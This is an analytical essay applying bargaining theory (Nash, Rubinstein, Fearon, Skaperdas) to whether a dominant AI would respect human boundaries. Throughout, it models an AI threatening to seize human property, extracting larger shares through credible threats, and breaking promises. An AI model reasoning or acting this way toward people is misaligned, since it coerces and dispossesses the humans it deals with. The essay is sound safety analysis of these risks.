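# Whether a Dominant AI Would Accept Other Parties' Boundaries as the Default in Bargaining

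## What a boundary-based default is, and why power puts it in doubt

A boundary-based default is the rule that when two parties bargain and fail to agree, each keeps what lies inside its own boundaries and leaves the other alone. A boundary here means a physical or recognised separation between a party and the rest of the world, such as skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Ordinary commerce works this way. If a customer rejects the price, they keep their money and the shopkeeper keeps the goods. Some AI safety researchers think the same rule could help govern dealings between very different agents, including people and far more capable AI systems.

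Some agents, however, have a better fallback than walking away. A dominant agent, meaning one that would very probably win an open conflict with the others it deals with, can simply take things. Whether it would have any reason to accept the boundary-based default depends partly on its values, but much of the question is about bargaining. The terms for discussing that come from a short economics paper.

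### A bargaining problem in numbers

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) worked out how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way. In the paper's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Each man puts his own value on every object, and a collection is worth the sum of its parts. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, which are worth 12 to him in total. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, which are worth 6 to him. Both can gain from trade because they value the objects differently. Bill values the pen at 10, for instance, while Jack values it at 1.

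If Bill and Jack fail to agree, each goes home with what he brought. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the two sides get when bargaining fails, here 12 for Bill and 6 for Jack.

The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' payoffs under the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. Only deals that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff count. In Bill and Jack's case, Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill ends with 24, a gain of 12, and Jack ends with 11, a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a larger product.

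The product rule follows from a few conditions on a reasonable solution. No other deal should make both parties better off. If the situation is symmetrical, the two should gain equally. And if the parties would settle on a certain deal, removing some of the deals they rejected should not change their choice. Nash proved that, when utilities have no natural scale, only the product rule meets all of these conditions. The formula includes d₁ and d₂, which matters here because a party whose fallback improves gets a better deal, even if the fallback never happens.

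Nash settled the fallback by assumption. In the 1950 paper, neither person can do anything that affects the other's well-being without the other's consent, so Jack's pen stays with Jack until Jack hands it over. In other words, the original model already contains a boundary-based default, as a premise. (Nash dropped the premise in 1953, in a model where each side chooses what it will do to the other if talks fail.)

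### Critch's proposal

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, suggests in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) where such a premise might come from. Critch observes that fallbacks are rarely fixed in practice. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, for example, the other party may go to the police instead of going home, so behaviour inside the negotiation has changed the payoffs outside it. A constant "walk away price" only makes sense if each party has a safe and stable place to walk away to, which for many people is their home. Norms such as minding one's own business and not threatening to attack people therefore simplify bargaining as a side effect, because they give everyone a well-defined fallback.

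Critch argues that game theory needs a canonical disagreement point but does not supply one. The standard axioms fix an agent's utility function only up to a change of scale and a shift, so nothing in the function marks an outcome as "zero". When agents meet repeatedly or can make binding commitments, folk theorems show that an enormous range of outcomes can be stable. A canonical disagreement point would narrow that range. Boundaries look like good candidates for defining one because they are more than conventions. A membrane or a wall separates the inside of a living system from its surroundings, and that separation does not depend only on the system's own opinion.

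To find out what fallback a party really has, Critch would ask what protections exist before the negotiation begins, and names three, in order:

- There may be a physical boundary around each agent, strong enough that the agent can disengage and use its resources inside.
- Failing that, there may be a social convention that protects the boundary.
- Failing that too, the agents might have decided to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, that is, from a position in which nobody knows which party they will turn out to be. If so, they may in effect have agreed on a convention without ever communicating.

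Critch labels this part of the essay "research ideas" and offers no proof that agents would converge on boundaries. He says only that the veil-of-ignorance step "might" hold.

In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov describes a hierarchy of bargains. If a bargain cannot go ahead without violating someone's boundaries, the encounter escalates away from trade and towards conflict, and the parties may then bargain again from tighter boundaries. If that fails, they escalate again. A farmer's boundary might be the farm at first, then the house, then only the farmer's own body. Each level has a boundary-based default, but each default is worth less to the farmer than the one before. So we need to know which boundary a strong agent will respect, not only that it will respect one.

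### What changes when one side can take

Now suppose Bill can take all four of Jack's things, which Nash's premise rules out. Bill is certain to succeed, but he would lose something through effort, injury or damage. Everything the two men own is worth a total of 34 to Bill.

If Bill's losses from taking everything exceed 22, he would end up with less than the 12 he started with, so he goes home when talks fail and the boundary-based default holds without anyone enforcing it. If his losses are below 22, he would rather take everything than go home, and Jack's fallback drops from 6 to nothing. If they are below 10, Bill would rather take everything than accept the 24 that Nash's original solution gives him. The table applies the same product rule, using what Bill would do after failed talks as the disagreement point, and assumes that both men keep any deal they make.

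| Cost to Bill of taking Jack's things | If talks fail (Bill, Jack) | Nash bargaining deal (Bill, Jack) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12, 6 | 24, 11 |
| 14 | 20, 0 | 28, 8 |
| 2 | 32, 0 | 33, 2 |
| 0 | 34, 0 | no deal; Bill takes everything |

(When the cost is 2, Jack's payoff of 2 is an even chance of getting the book. Nash's model allows lotteries.)

Bill is the dominant agent in every row and is certain to win any fight. But Jack does anywhere from perfectly well to terribly, depending on how much Bill would lose in winning. Arguments about powerful AI often fail to distinguish these cases. An agent that would suffer serious losses in winning has a reason to bargain, and sometimes a reason to withdraw, while one that would lose almost nothing has very little reason to do either.

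Uncertainty about winning is a separate reason for restraint. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI capable enough to try to seize power, but not sure of success, might cooperate if it had the option. This argument applies to agents short of dominance, and it weakens as success becomes more certain. The prospect of heavy losses in a conflict would still restrain an agent that was sure to win.

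The case in the bottom row of the table is an old problem in philosophy. In *Of Justice*, from the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could hold no property against us, since "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". Hume applies this to animals, and then remarks that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them. The word "tempted" suggests that the Europeans were mistaken, and American Indians could in fact resist. A strong party that believes it is in the bottom row may be wrong too.

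Each of Critch's three protections looks weaker once one party is dominant, though not for the same reason.

The first source of protection is a boundary's physical strength, which a dominant agent can, by definition, very probably overcome. But the numbers above suggest that a wall can protect its owner without being impregnable. It only has to make entry cost more than the contents are worth to the intruder. If Jack buys a lock that raises Bill's cost from 14 to 24, Jack's fallback returns to 6 and his deal to 11, even though Bill could still break the lock. Whether people could make entry costly enough to deter a much more capable AI is an empirical question, and the prospects are not encouraging.

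Conventions need someone to uphold them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and can either trade for or steal zinc that humans own. Stealing is the AI's best outcome if it goes unpunished and its worst if humans impose sanctions, so it trades only if it expects sanctions for stealing. Humans impose them only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. If humans can't punish theft and the two sides meet only once, this AI has no reason to follow the convention.

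A convention might also influence agents because everyone can recognise it. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) argues that very diverse civilisations would answer "stealing is bad" if they were all trying to give the same answer. Stealing here means violating another agent's resource boundaries in a way that upsets stable expectations of control. But the essay separates recognising a norm from endorsing or following it, and a civilisation could know that the norm exists and still rob its neighbours. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay, Wei Dai went further. He imagined a civilisation of countless agents all aligned to one central superintelligence, which took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of conquest. Such a civilisation might regard stealing as efficient, or never think of it as a moral question. Critch replied by pressing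 for definitions of "stealing" and "good". That is a fair defence of the essay's argument, which concerns what agents would say in a coordination game, but it doesn't give the dominant agent a motive to follow the norm.

The remaining agreement is the hypothetical one behind the veil of ignorance, but nobody actually made it, and the dominant agent already knows which side it is on. Even a real agreement may not survive a change in power. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a deal in which a young AI that humans could still shut down offers them a large share of the universe's resources in exchange for being allowed to grow. It advises against the deal, arguing in part that an AI would probably not value keeping promises for its own sake. If that is right, it is hard to see why an AI would be more likely to honor an agreement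 it never made.

### Peace, respect for boundaries, and welfare

"Would a dominant AI leave us alone?" can mean at least three things: whether there would be peace, whether the AI would respect boundaries (and in particular treat them as the fallback when it bargains), and whether the weaker side would be better off than if the stronger had never existed.

In the example of Bill and Jack, Bill's power to take Jack's things changes the terms of their bargain even though he never uses it. When Bill's losses from taking them would be 14, Jack hands over the pen, the toy and the knife, and gets the book and the whip in return. An onlooker would see a voluntary swap in which nobody crossed a boundary. Jack ends up with 8, which is more than the 6 he would have had alone but less than the 11 he would have had if Bill had accepted the boundary-based default. When Bill's losses from taking would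 be 2, there is still no fight, but Jack is left with a third of what he would have had on his own.

The no-interaction baseline is what each side would have if the other did not exist. In Nash's example it coincides with the disagreement point, since each man goes home with what he already owned, but the two can differ in either direction. Suppose Jack depends on an unowned stream and Bill drains it upstream. Bill has not touched anything inside Jack's boundary, but Jack is worse off than if Bill had never existed. A boundary-based default protects what is already inside a boundary but doesn't stop a neighbour from using up everything outside it, which is a serious gap if the neighbour is a fast-growing AI.

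Theories that ground morality or government in an agreement need a starting point to which people return if they fail to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists may make this starting point more or less hostile. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects two hostile versions: James Buchanan's, which starts from the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, and John Harsanyi's, which starts from where each side's threats would leave them. Gauthier's own starting point forbids bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others, and he derives rights to person and property from this constraint. It is probably the closest thing in philosophy to a boundary-based default. Gauthier also argues that cooperation without the constraint tends to be unstable. But this argument gives people a reason to accept the constraint only insofar as they expect to gain by cooperating,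 and Bill has nothing to gain in the bottom row of the table.

Thompson's paper shows why it helps to keep the questions separate. After the zinc case, Thompson takes away humanity's protections one at a time. If humans cannot punish the AI but can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how much it takes. If they have nowhere to flee, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, because ruining them would shrink its future takings. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and the AI does better by paying in advance for goods that do not yet exist. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that humans can neither punish nor escape. This may well be right, and it would be good news about survival, but it is not evidence that the AI would respect boundaries, since the patient AI in the model crosses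 them every time it takes part of what humans produce.

### What could count as evidence

Formal models can show whether accepting the default is consistent with self-interest under given assumptions about costs, rivals and the future, but not whether those assumptions hold for any real AI.

Some experiments give people unequal power over real money and record what they do with it. If people exploit a helpless partner despite having a sense of fairness, an agent without one would presumably do so too. But if they hold back, their sense of fairness may be the only reason, and an AI might not share it.

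Historical cases involve much higher stakes, and treaties often record the terms of a settlement as well as the fact of peace. We need those terms to detect a threat in the background. But conquerors have nearly always lost something by conquest, so history is better evidence about the cases in the middle of the table than about those at the bottom.

Tests of AI models are the only direct observations of the kind of agent in question. They can show whether current models treat another party's property as off limits when the models have the power to take it. But the tests are small games with little at stake, so good behavior in them doesn't show what a model would do in Bill's position.

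## Bargaining models in which threats decide what happens without a deal

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) introduced a bargaining model with variable threats. Each side chooses what it will do if there is no deal, to shift the disagreement point in its own favor. The model gives no special status to the boundary-based default. Leaving the other side alone is one option among several, and for a strong party it is often a poor one.

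### The two-stage game

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe Nash's game in two stages. In the first, each side independently commits to what it will do if talks fail. Nash calls this a threat, even if the action is as harmless as going home. The two threats determine the no-deal payoffs, d₁ and d₂. In the second stage, the parties get the Nash bargaining solution with (d₁, d₂) as the disagreement point, so each side chooses its threat purely for its effect on the deal.

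Nash also modelled how stage two might play out. Each side demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both sides get what they asked for, and if not, both carry out their threats. This demand game has many equilibria, because almost any efficient split is stable once both sides expect it. Nash then made the parties slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible. As that uncertainty approaches zero, only the product-maximizing split remains an equilibrium.

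The arithmetic is simple when payoffs are transferable, meaning that both sides value some resource in proportion to its amount and can pay each other in it. Let M be the largest total the two can produce together. The best deal always yields M, and the Nash solution splits the gain over the no-deal payoffs equally. Side 1 therefore gets

d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (M + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Only the difference between the no-deal payoffs, d₁ − d₂, matters. Side 1 wants to maximize it and side 2 wants to minimize it, so choosing threats is a zero-sum contest, which has a definite value, D, if the sides may randomize. Side 1, the stronger side, gets (M + D)/2 and side 2 gets (M − D)/2.

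Suppose an AI and a group of humans could run a joint project worth 12 in total. If they reach no deal, the AI can leave the humans' boundary alone or seize what is inside it, and the humans can yield or resist.

| If talks fail | AI | Humans | Difference | Deal (AI, humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves the boundary alone | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7, 5 |
| AI seizes, humans yield | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10.5, 1.5 |
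| AI seizes, humans resist | 7 | 0 | 7 | 9.5, 2.5 |

The humans would prefer the first row, but the AI chooses whether to threaten seizure, and it does better by threatening it whatever the humans threaten. That leaves the humans to choose between the other two rows. Resisting would save none of their property, but it would lower the AI's payoff by 2, so they threaten to resist and get 2.5 instead of 1.5. D is then 7, the deal gives the AI 9.5 and the humans 2.5, and neither threat is carried out. The humans get half of what the boundary-based default would have given them, and less than the 4 they would have had if the AI had refused to deal and left them alone.

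In general, when a threat improves the threatener's no-deal payoff relative to the other side's, the threatener's share rises by half of that improvement. Seizure against resistance lowers the humans' no-deal payoff by 4 and raises the AI's by 1. This is a relative improvement of 5 for the AI, so its share rises by 2.5.

The gain is split equally because Nash also assumed, in 1950, that the bargainers "are equal in bargaining skill". People facing a far more capable AI probably could not count on that. If the AI captured the whole gain from the deal, the humans would get only their no-deal payoff, which is 4 under the boundary-based default and nothing under a threat of seizure. So the disagreement point matters even more to a weak bargainer, because it sets the least they can end up with.

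### The coco value

Other theorists reached the same formula by different routes. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out that the solutions of Nash, Raiffa and Selten coincide for two-person games with transferable payoffs. They calculate the common solution by splitting the game in two. If an outcome pays A to one player and B to the other, each player's payoff is the sum of a shared part, (A + B)/2, and an opposed part, (A − B)/2 for the first player and (B − A)/2 for the second. A player's "coco" value (for cooperative-competitive) is the best result of the shared game plus that player's minimax value in the opposed game. In the 12-unit example, the shared game gives each side 6 and the opposed game moves 3.5 from the humans to the AI, so the AI again gets 9.5 and the humans 2.5.

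Kalai and Kalai's example is about two hot-dog vendors who can each sell at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they set up in the same place. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Together they could make $680, with the higher-earning vendor at the beach and the other at the airport. The coco value is $440 and $240, so the higher-earning vendor pays the other $160 to go to the airport. Each vendor threatens only to sell at the beach, which is ordinary competition and what each would do anyway.

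Seizing property is different, but the coco value treats it the same way. Kalai and Kalai derive the value partly from an axiom that an extra strategy never lowers a player's payoff. They defend the axiom from an arbiter's point of view, arguing that it is natural not to punish people for revealing more options. But a new weapon is also an extra strategy. In the 12-unit example, the option of seizing property raises the AI's share from 7 to 9.5 without adding anything to the total.

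Kalai and Kalai also note that the value applies only when the players can make binding agreements with side payments and care only about expected amounts, not risk. The first condition is hard for humans and an AI to meet.

### Threats the AI would regret carrying out

Now suppose the humans can resist more effectively, so that seizure brings the AI only 5. Leaving the boundary alone would bring it 6, so it would be worse off if it carried out the threat. In Nash's model it makes the threat anyway. Without a deal, the AI would get 5 more than the humans if it threatens seizure and 2 more if it doesn't. The threat therefore raises the AI's share of the deal by 1.5, to 8.5, and leaves the humans with 3.5. The AI would gain something from the threat even if the fight left it with only 2.1, because it would lose 3.9 compared with leaving the boundary alone, while the humans would lose 4.

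This result depends on the threats being binding. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist John Harsanyi explains that Nash's cooperative games allow both enforceable agreements and "irrevocable threats", while non-cooperative games allow neither. If nothing binds the AI, it won't carry out its threat when talks fail, because it would get 5 by doing so and 6 by holding back. Humans who expect to resist can work this out in advance, so they ignore the threat and the deal goes back to 7 and 5.

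A threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest when the time came. Reinhard Selten built this test into game theory with subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's plan to be sensible even at points in the game that nobody expects to reach. The test rules out bluffs, but a party strong enough to gain by carrying out its threat can still use it. In the original example, where seizing against resistance brings the AI 7, the threat is credible and the humans still get 2.5.

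The humans' threat has to pass the same test. They get nothing whether they resist or yield, so it isn't clear that they would bother to resist, and if they yield, seizing brings the AI 9. Suppose resisting leaves them slightly worse off than yielding, at −1. The outcome then depends on who can make a binding threat:

- If both sides can, the difference is 6 and the deal is 9 and 3.
- If only the humans can, the AI faces certain resistance and would go home, so the deal is 7 and 5.
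- If the humans can't, they would yield. The AI would seize without needing to commit to anything, and the deal is 10.5 and 1.5.

The assumption that threats are binding therefore doesn't simply favour the stronger party, because an AI facing people who cannot commit to resisting gains nothing from making commitments of its own.

The assumption does not always hold. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that saying you would fight does not make it true, and that even when it is true, saying so does not always make others believe it. Nations have bluffed, and they have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds. It helps to arrange matters so that fighting really would be the likely response. *Credible Commitments* gives the example of the American troops stationed in Europe during the Cold War. A Soviet invasion would have killed tens of thousands of them, and the United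 States could then hardly have stayed out, whatever it had thought beforehand about a war over Western Europe.

An AI might come closer to Nash's ideal by handing the decision to a separate program with no discretion, but the other side would have to understand the program and believe that the AI could not switch it off. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an advanced AI might predict humans very well while remaining opaque to them, and some have argued that this would help the humans, because only they could make commitments that the other side could verify. This comes close to the case in the list above where only the humans can make a binding threat, which is the best case for them. But they would have to commit themselves to a damaging fight, which large groups of people may find difficult.

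Nash's assumption seems fair when both sides can set up visible, irrevocable mechanisms before they talk, and it is harmless when the threats are what each side would do anyway. It seems least fair when carrying out a threat is expensive and the threatener decides afresh after talks fail. (Abreu and Pearce find some support for Nash's threats in reputation, when bargaining goes on for a long time.)

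*The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari 2012) lists two ways to choose a disagreement point besides rational threats like Nash's. Both give odd results in the version where seizing against resistance leaves the AI with 5 and the humans with 0.

One option is to set the no-deal outcome at the payoff each side can guarantee itself even if the other tries to hurt it. The AI can guarantee itself 6 by leaving the boundary alone, and the humans can guarantee themselves nothing, so the deal gives the AI 9 and the humans 3. But the two guaranteed payoffs can't occur together, because when the AI leaves the boundary alone to get its 6, the humans get 4.

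The other is to use a focal equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour that the circumstances lead everyone to expect. Two patterns are stable in this version. In one, the humans would resist and the AI leaves them alone, which leads to a deal of 7 and 5. In the other, they would yield and the AI seizes, which leads to 10.5 and 1.5. Critch's idea that boundaries are natural fallbacks fits here, since a widely recognised convention could lead everyone to expect the peaceful pattern. But that pattern is stable only because resistance makes seizing unprofitable. In the original version, the AI does better by seizing whether or not the humans resist, so the peaceful pattern isn't stable.

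### Force as a way of leaving the talks

All of these methods treat the AI's use of force as what happens if there is no deal. But "no deal" can mean either that the parties are still talking or that one of them has walked out. Non-cooperative bargaining models distinguish these cases, and the distinction can greatly benefit the weaker side.

In the model of Rubinstein (1982), two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the gain by δ, a number slightly below 1. If whoever makes the offer can expect a share s of the gain, the other party can get the equivalent of δs by refusing and making the next offer, so they will accept δs or more. The proposer offers exactly δs, so 1 − s = δs and s = 1/(1 + δ), which is close to one half when rounds are short. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's axioms and Rubinstein's model are separate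 justifications for the same even split.

Suppose boundaries hold while the AI and the humans negotiate, and during that time the AI gets 6 and the humans get 4. A deal adds 2 to the total, and splitting that gain evenly gives the AI 7 and the humans 5. Now suppose the AI can break off talks whenever it likes and seize what it can. If seizing is worth 7 or less, the AI gains nothing by leaving, so its threat to leave isn't credible and the deal stays the same. If seizing is worth 9, the humans have to offer 9, but no more, and they keep 3.

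Under the outside-option principle, an alternative that a party can reach only by abandoning the talks affects the deal only if it beats what the party would have got by staying. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) discusses the defence of this principle by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), who compared a "split-the-difference" rule, which counts every improvement in the alternative, with a "deal-me-out" rule, which counts the alternative only when it would tempt someone to leave. They supported deal-me-out with an alternating-offers model and experiments.

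The table compares three treatments of the AI's power. The value of seizing is taken as given, and the humans are assumed to get nothing if the AI seizes. Each entry gives the AI's share first.

| Value of seizing to the AI | Nash's binding threats | Even split from what the AI would actually do | Seizing as an exit from talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10.5, 1.5 | 10.5, 1.5 | 9, 3 |
| 7 | 9.5, 2.5 | 9.5, 2.5 | 7, 5 |
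| 5 | 8.5, 3.5 | 7, 5 | 7, 5 |

In the middle row, the AI would rather seize than walk away, so its threat passes the credibility test. Yet in the exit model it accepts the same deal that the boundary-based default would produce, because that deal is already as good for it as seizing. A strong agent therefore has a self-interested reason to bargain as if boundaries counted, even if it doesn't respect them. Resistance also helps the humans more in the exit model. If it lowers the value of seizing from 9 to 7, they gain 2, compared with 1 in Nash's model.

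The principle rests on some strong assumptions, however.

The AI has to respect the boundary while it bargains. An agent that can seize everything can presumably also take a little at a time during the talks, and then the payoffs from waiting are no longer 6 and 4. Abreu and Pearce mention models in which the parties' actions affect each other's payoffs before they agree. Even when the parties take turns making offers and have no private information, these models can have many equilibria, some with long delays, so they don't give a firm prediction.

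The disagreement point also depends on why the parties are in a hurry. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) distinguished impatience from the fear that talks will collapse by accident. If fear of collapse pushes the two sides to settle, and a collapse would lead to seizure, then the payoffs from seizure become the disagreement point and the second column of the table applies to the humans again. Unstable talks are therefore bad for the weaker side, even if nobody intends to break them off.

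Finally, leaving has to mean giving up the deal. Suppose the AI can seize the property, keep it, and then reopen talks about the joint project, which is still worth 12. If the new talks start with the AI holding 5 and the humans 0, the new deal gives them 8.5 and 3.5. Ignoring losses along the way, the AI would then be better off seizing the property, and a threat that looked like a bluff becomes credible. The exit model protects the humans only if a seizure would ruin the project or end the relationship for good.

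Ray and Vohra's axioms leave open whether an individual's fallback should count as a disagreement payoff or as an outside option, so a theorist has to decide by looking at how the parties would deal with each other.

### Solutions that do not reward threats

Some theorists have looked for a bargaining rule under which making threats would bring no advantage. An obvious candidate is the rule in the middle column of the table, which starts from what each side would do out of self-interest without a deal and splits the gain evenly. But under this rule, a tiny change in the AI's costs can shift more than 2 units between the sides, which gives the AI a strong motive to misstate those costs. If fighting would bring the AI 5.9, then without a deal it would go home, and the deal is 7 and 5. If fighting would bring it 6.1, it would fight instead of going home, and the deal is 9.05 and 2.95.

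The ROSE value (short for random-order surplus extraction), a proposal from the online forum LessWrong, avoids the jump. Suppose one side moves first, against an opponent who will do what is best for itself. The first mover picks an action and then pays the opponent just enough to choose the reply that maximizes the total. If T is the largest total available after that action, and F is the most the opponent could get by replying selfishly, the first mover can extract T − F. If E₁ and E₂ are the most that sides 1 and 2 could each extract by moving first, side 1's ROSE value is (M + E₁ − E₂)/2. This is the coco formula, except that the contest is over extracting gains instead of getting ahead of the other side.

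Suppose the first mover acquires a device that destroys h units of the opponent's payoff whatever the opponent does. T and F both fall by h, so T − F stays the same and the first mover gains nothing from the device. Under the coco value, the first mover would gain h/2.

When only one side can act and the other can only pay, the rule gives the acting side the most it could have obtained selfishly, and the payer keeps the rest. Suppose the AI is the acting side, and it would get 6 by leaving the humans alone and less than 6 from the joint project before any payment. If seizing is worth 5 to the AI, the AI and the humans each get 6. If seizing is worth 9, the AI gets 9 and the humans get 3.

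So the ROSE value gives no reward for harm that the AI would inflict purely as leverage, but it compensates the AI in full for giving up a profitable theft. One can defend this by arguing that an agent needs compensation to give up something that truly benefits it. But a boundary-based default would require the parties to agree that gains from crossing a boundary don't count, and the ROSE formula doesn't require that.

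Even on its own terms, the proposal is weak against conditional threats. If the AI will do damage only when the humans refuse to give in, as in "Pay, or I seize," the damage lowers F but leaves T unchanged, so the AI can extract more. The ROSE value does limit the reward for such threats, which depends on what the threatener would get if the other side gave in, not on how much damage it could do. The proposal also lacks an argument from more basic assumptions about agents' behavior that they would arrive at the rule.

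The weaker side could also adopt its own policy of refusing unfair demands often enough that the AI gains nothing by making them. Suppose the humans think a fair split gives the AI 7 and them 5, and the AI has bound itself to seize if they refuse, which would bring it 5. It demands 8.5. If the humans accept with probability p, the AI expects 8.5p + 5(1 − p), which is below 7 whenever p is less than 4/7. If the AI knows they accept slightly less often than that, it has no reason to make the demand. If it makes the demand anyway, the policy hurts the humans, who then expect about 2 instead of the 3.5 they would get by giving in.

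But the policy works only because a refusal leaves the AI with less than its fair share. If the AI would get 7 by seizing, even against resistance, it loses nothing by demanding 9.5, however often the humans refuse.

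## What conflict costs the stronger side

Much therefore depends on what the AI would lose in a fight. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational leaders would ever fight. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a way of dividing it that leaves both better off than a war would.

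### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, so any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both. If one player instead has a 95 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth $75 to that player and minus $15 to the other. Some splits are still better for both than fighting, but all of them give the stronger player more than $75, and the weaker player would rather accept nothing than fight.

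More generally, suppose the whole stake is worth 1. The stronger side wins with probability p and loses c by fighting, so it accepts any share of at least p − c. The weaker side loses w by fighting, so fighting is worth 1 − p − w to it. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, gives the stronger side between p − c and p + w (or 1, if p + w is larger). This range is never empty as long as fighting causes losses. Fearon's result assumes that the sides can divide the stake as finely as they like, that neither enjoys gambling, and that p has a true value even if they estimate it differently.

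The range guarantees that some peaceful division exists, but the boundary-based default may not be one of them. Under the default, the weaker side keeps q and the stronger side gets 1 − q. The stronger side prefers this to fighting only if 1 − q is at least p − c, which means

q ≤ 1 − p + c.

Suppose an AI has a 95 percent chance of winning a fight, and fighting would cost it 3 percent of what is at stake. Fighting is then worth 92 percent of the stakes to the AI, so a rational AI would not attack people who hold 8 percent or less. If people hold 20 percent, the default would give the AI only 80 percent, and it would rather fight. If fighting would cost people 4 percent, they expect to get 1 percent from it, so any deal that leaves them with between 1 and 8 percent is still better for both sides than fighting. But people would have to give up at least 12 of their 20 percentage points to get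 such a deal.

Even the 8 percent may be too generous, because Fearon's model assumes that the winner takes everything, so an AI that attacks and loses also forfeits its own holdings. If the AI instead kept its holdings after a failed attack, it would gain q with probability p and lose c, the cost of the attack, whether or not it won. The other party's holdings would then be safe only if q is at most c/p.

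| Chance of winning (p) | Cost of fighting (c) | Safe holdings if a defeated AI loses everything | Safe holdings if a defeated AI loses only c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 8% | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 4% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

As p approaches 1, the two columns converge and safety depends only on c, as it did for Jack when Bill was certain to win.

Both q and c are fractions of the same total, so economic growth doesn't help people against an AI that is certain to win. If the AI's wealth grows while people's property and weapons stay the same, q and c shrink together. Growth does help when the AI might be defeated and would then lose everything, because a richer AI has more to lose, though it is probably also more likely to win.

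The early period looks especially bad because people now own nearly everything. If an AI became dominant while people still held 90 percent of what was at stake, then with p at 0.95, the default would be safe only if the AI lost at least 85 percent of the total by fighting.

Fearon traces wars between rational parties to two problems. A party may have private information about its strength and a reason to misstate it, or it may be unable to bind itself to a deal that both sides prefer. The first problem could hurt a weak party badly. In the example with p at 0.95, the AI insists on 92 percent. If people wrongly believe they have more than a 12 percent chance of winning, they will insist on more than the remaining 8 percent, and the two sides will fight a war they could have avoided.

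### Which costs deter a sure winner

Some costs of fighting deter a party that might lose but have no effect on one that is certain to win. *Bargaining Versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) sets out several conditions that make settlement attractive, but they apply rather differently when the stronger side's probability of winning is close to 1.

In Skaperdas's basic case, only the loser suffers the destruction. If that damage is as large as the whole prize, a side with a 95 percent chance of winning will settle for 90 percent of the prize. With a 99 percent chance it insists on 98 percent, and a sure winner insists on everything. Risk aversion also gives a side less reason to settle as its victory becomes more certain. If an AI values resources by their square root, it values a 95 percent chance of everything the same as a guaranteed 90.25 percent. Even if fighting destroyed nothing, it would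 leave people up to 9.75 percent to avoid the gamble, but an AI certain to win would have no gamble to avoid.

To deter a dominant AI, people have to be able to damage its own holdings, or something it needs and can't replace, even while losing. Destroying their own property isn't enough, because if they destroy half of what they hold as the AI seizes it, the AI still gains the other half. Nuclear weapons give states this ability against each other, and Skaperdas thinks the severity of nuclear war has helped prevent one so far.

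Diminishing returns make conquest less worthwhile even when victory is certain. If land is useful only in combination with other things, a conqueror ends up with more land than it can use well. Suppose an AI's output rises with the square root of its resources, and conquest would reduce its output by 3 percent of the maximum. Other parties could then hold up to 5.9 percent of all resources before the AI would gain by taking them, compared with 3 percent if output were proportional to resources. The threshold is higher because the last few percent of resources add less to output.

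Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Skaperdas gives the example of a plain that is worth more under one ruler, who can build a single irrigation and transport system. If output rises with the square of resources, the safe holdings fall to 1.5 percent. Increasing returns can also eliminate every peaceful split. With p = 0.95, c = 0.03 and w = 0.04 again, and both sides' output rising with the square of what they hold, the AI needs about 96 percent of the resources to match what it expects from fighting and people need 10 percent, which adds up to more than 100 percent.

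Indivisible goods are an extreme case. Fearon mentions the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, in which only one candidate could become king. But he doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, since states can pay each other or link one issue to another. Lotteries work too, and Mafia families have apparently used them to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the good is indivisible. Between people and an AI, the hardest thing to divide might be a decision, such as whether people may build a rival AI. In the example above, both sides would prefer a lottery that gave the AI a 94 percent chance of getting its way to fighting, provided that the AI would accept losing.

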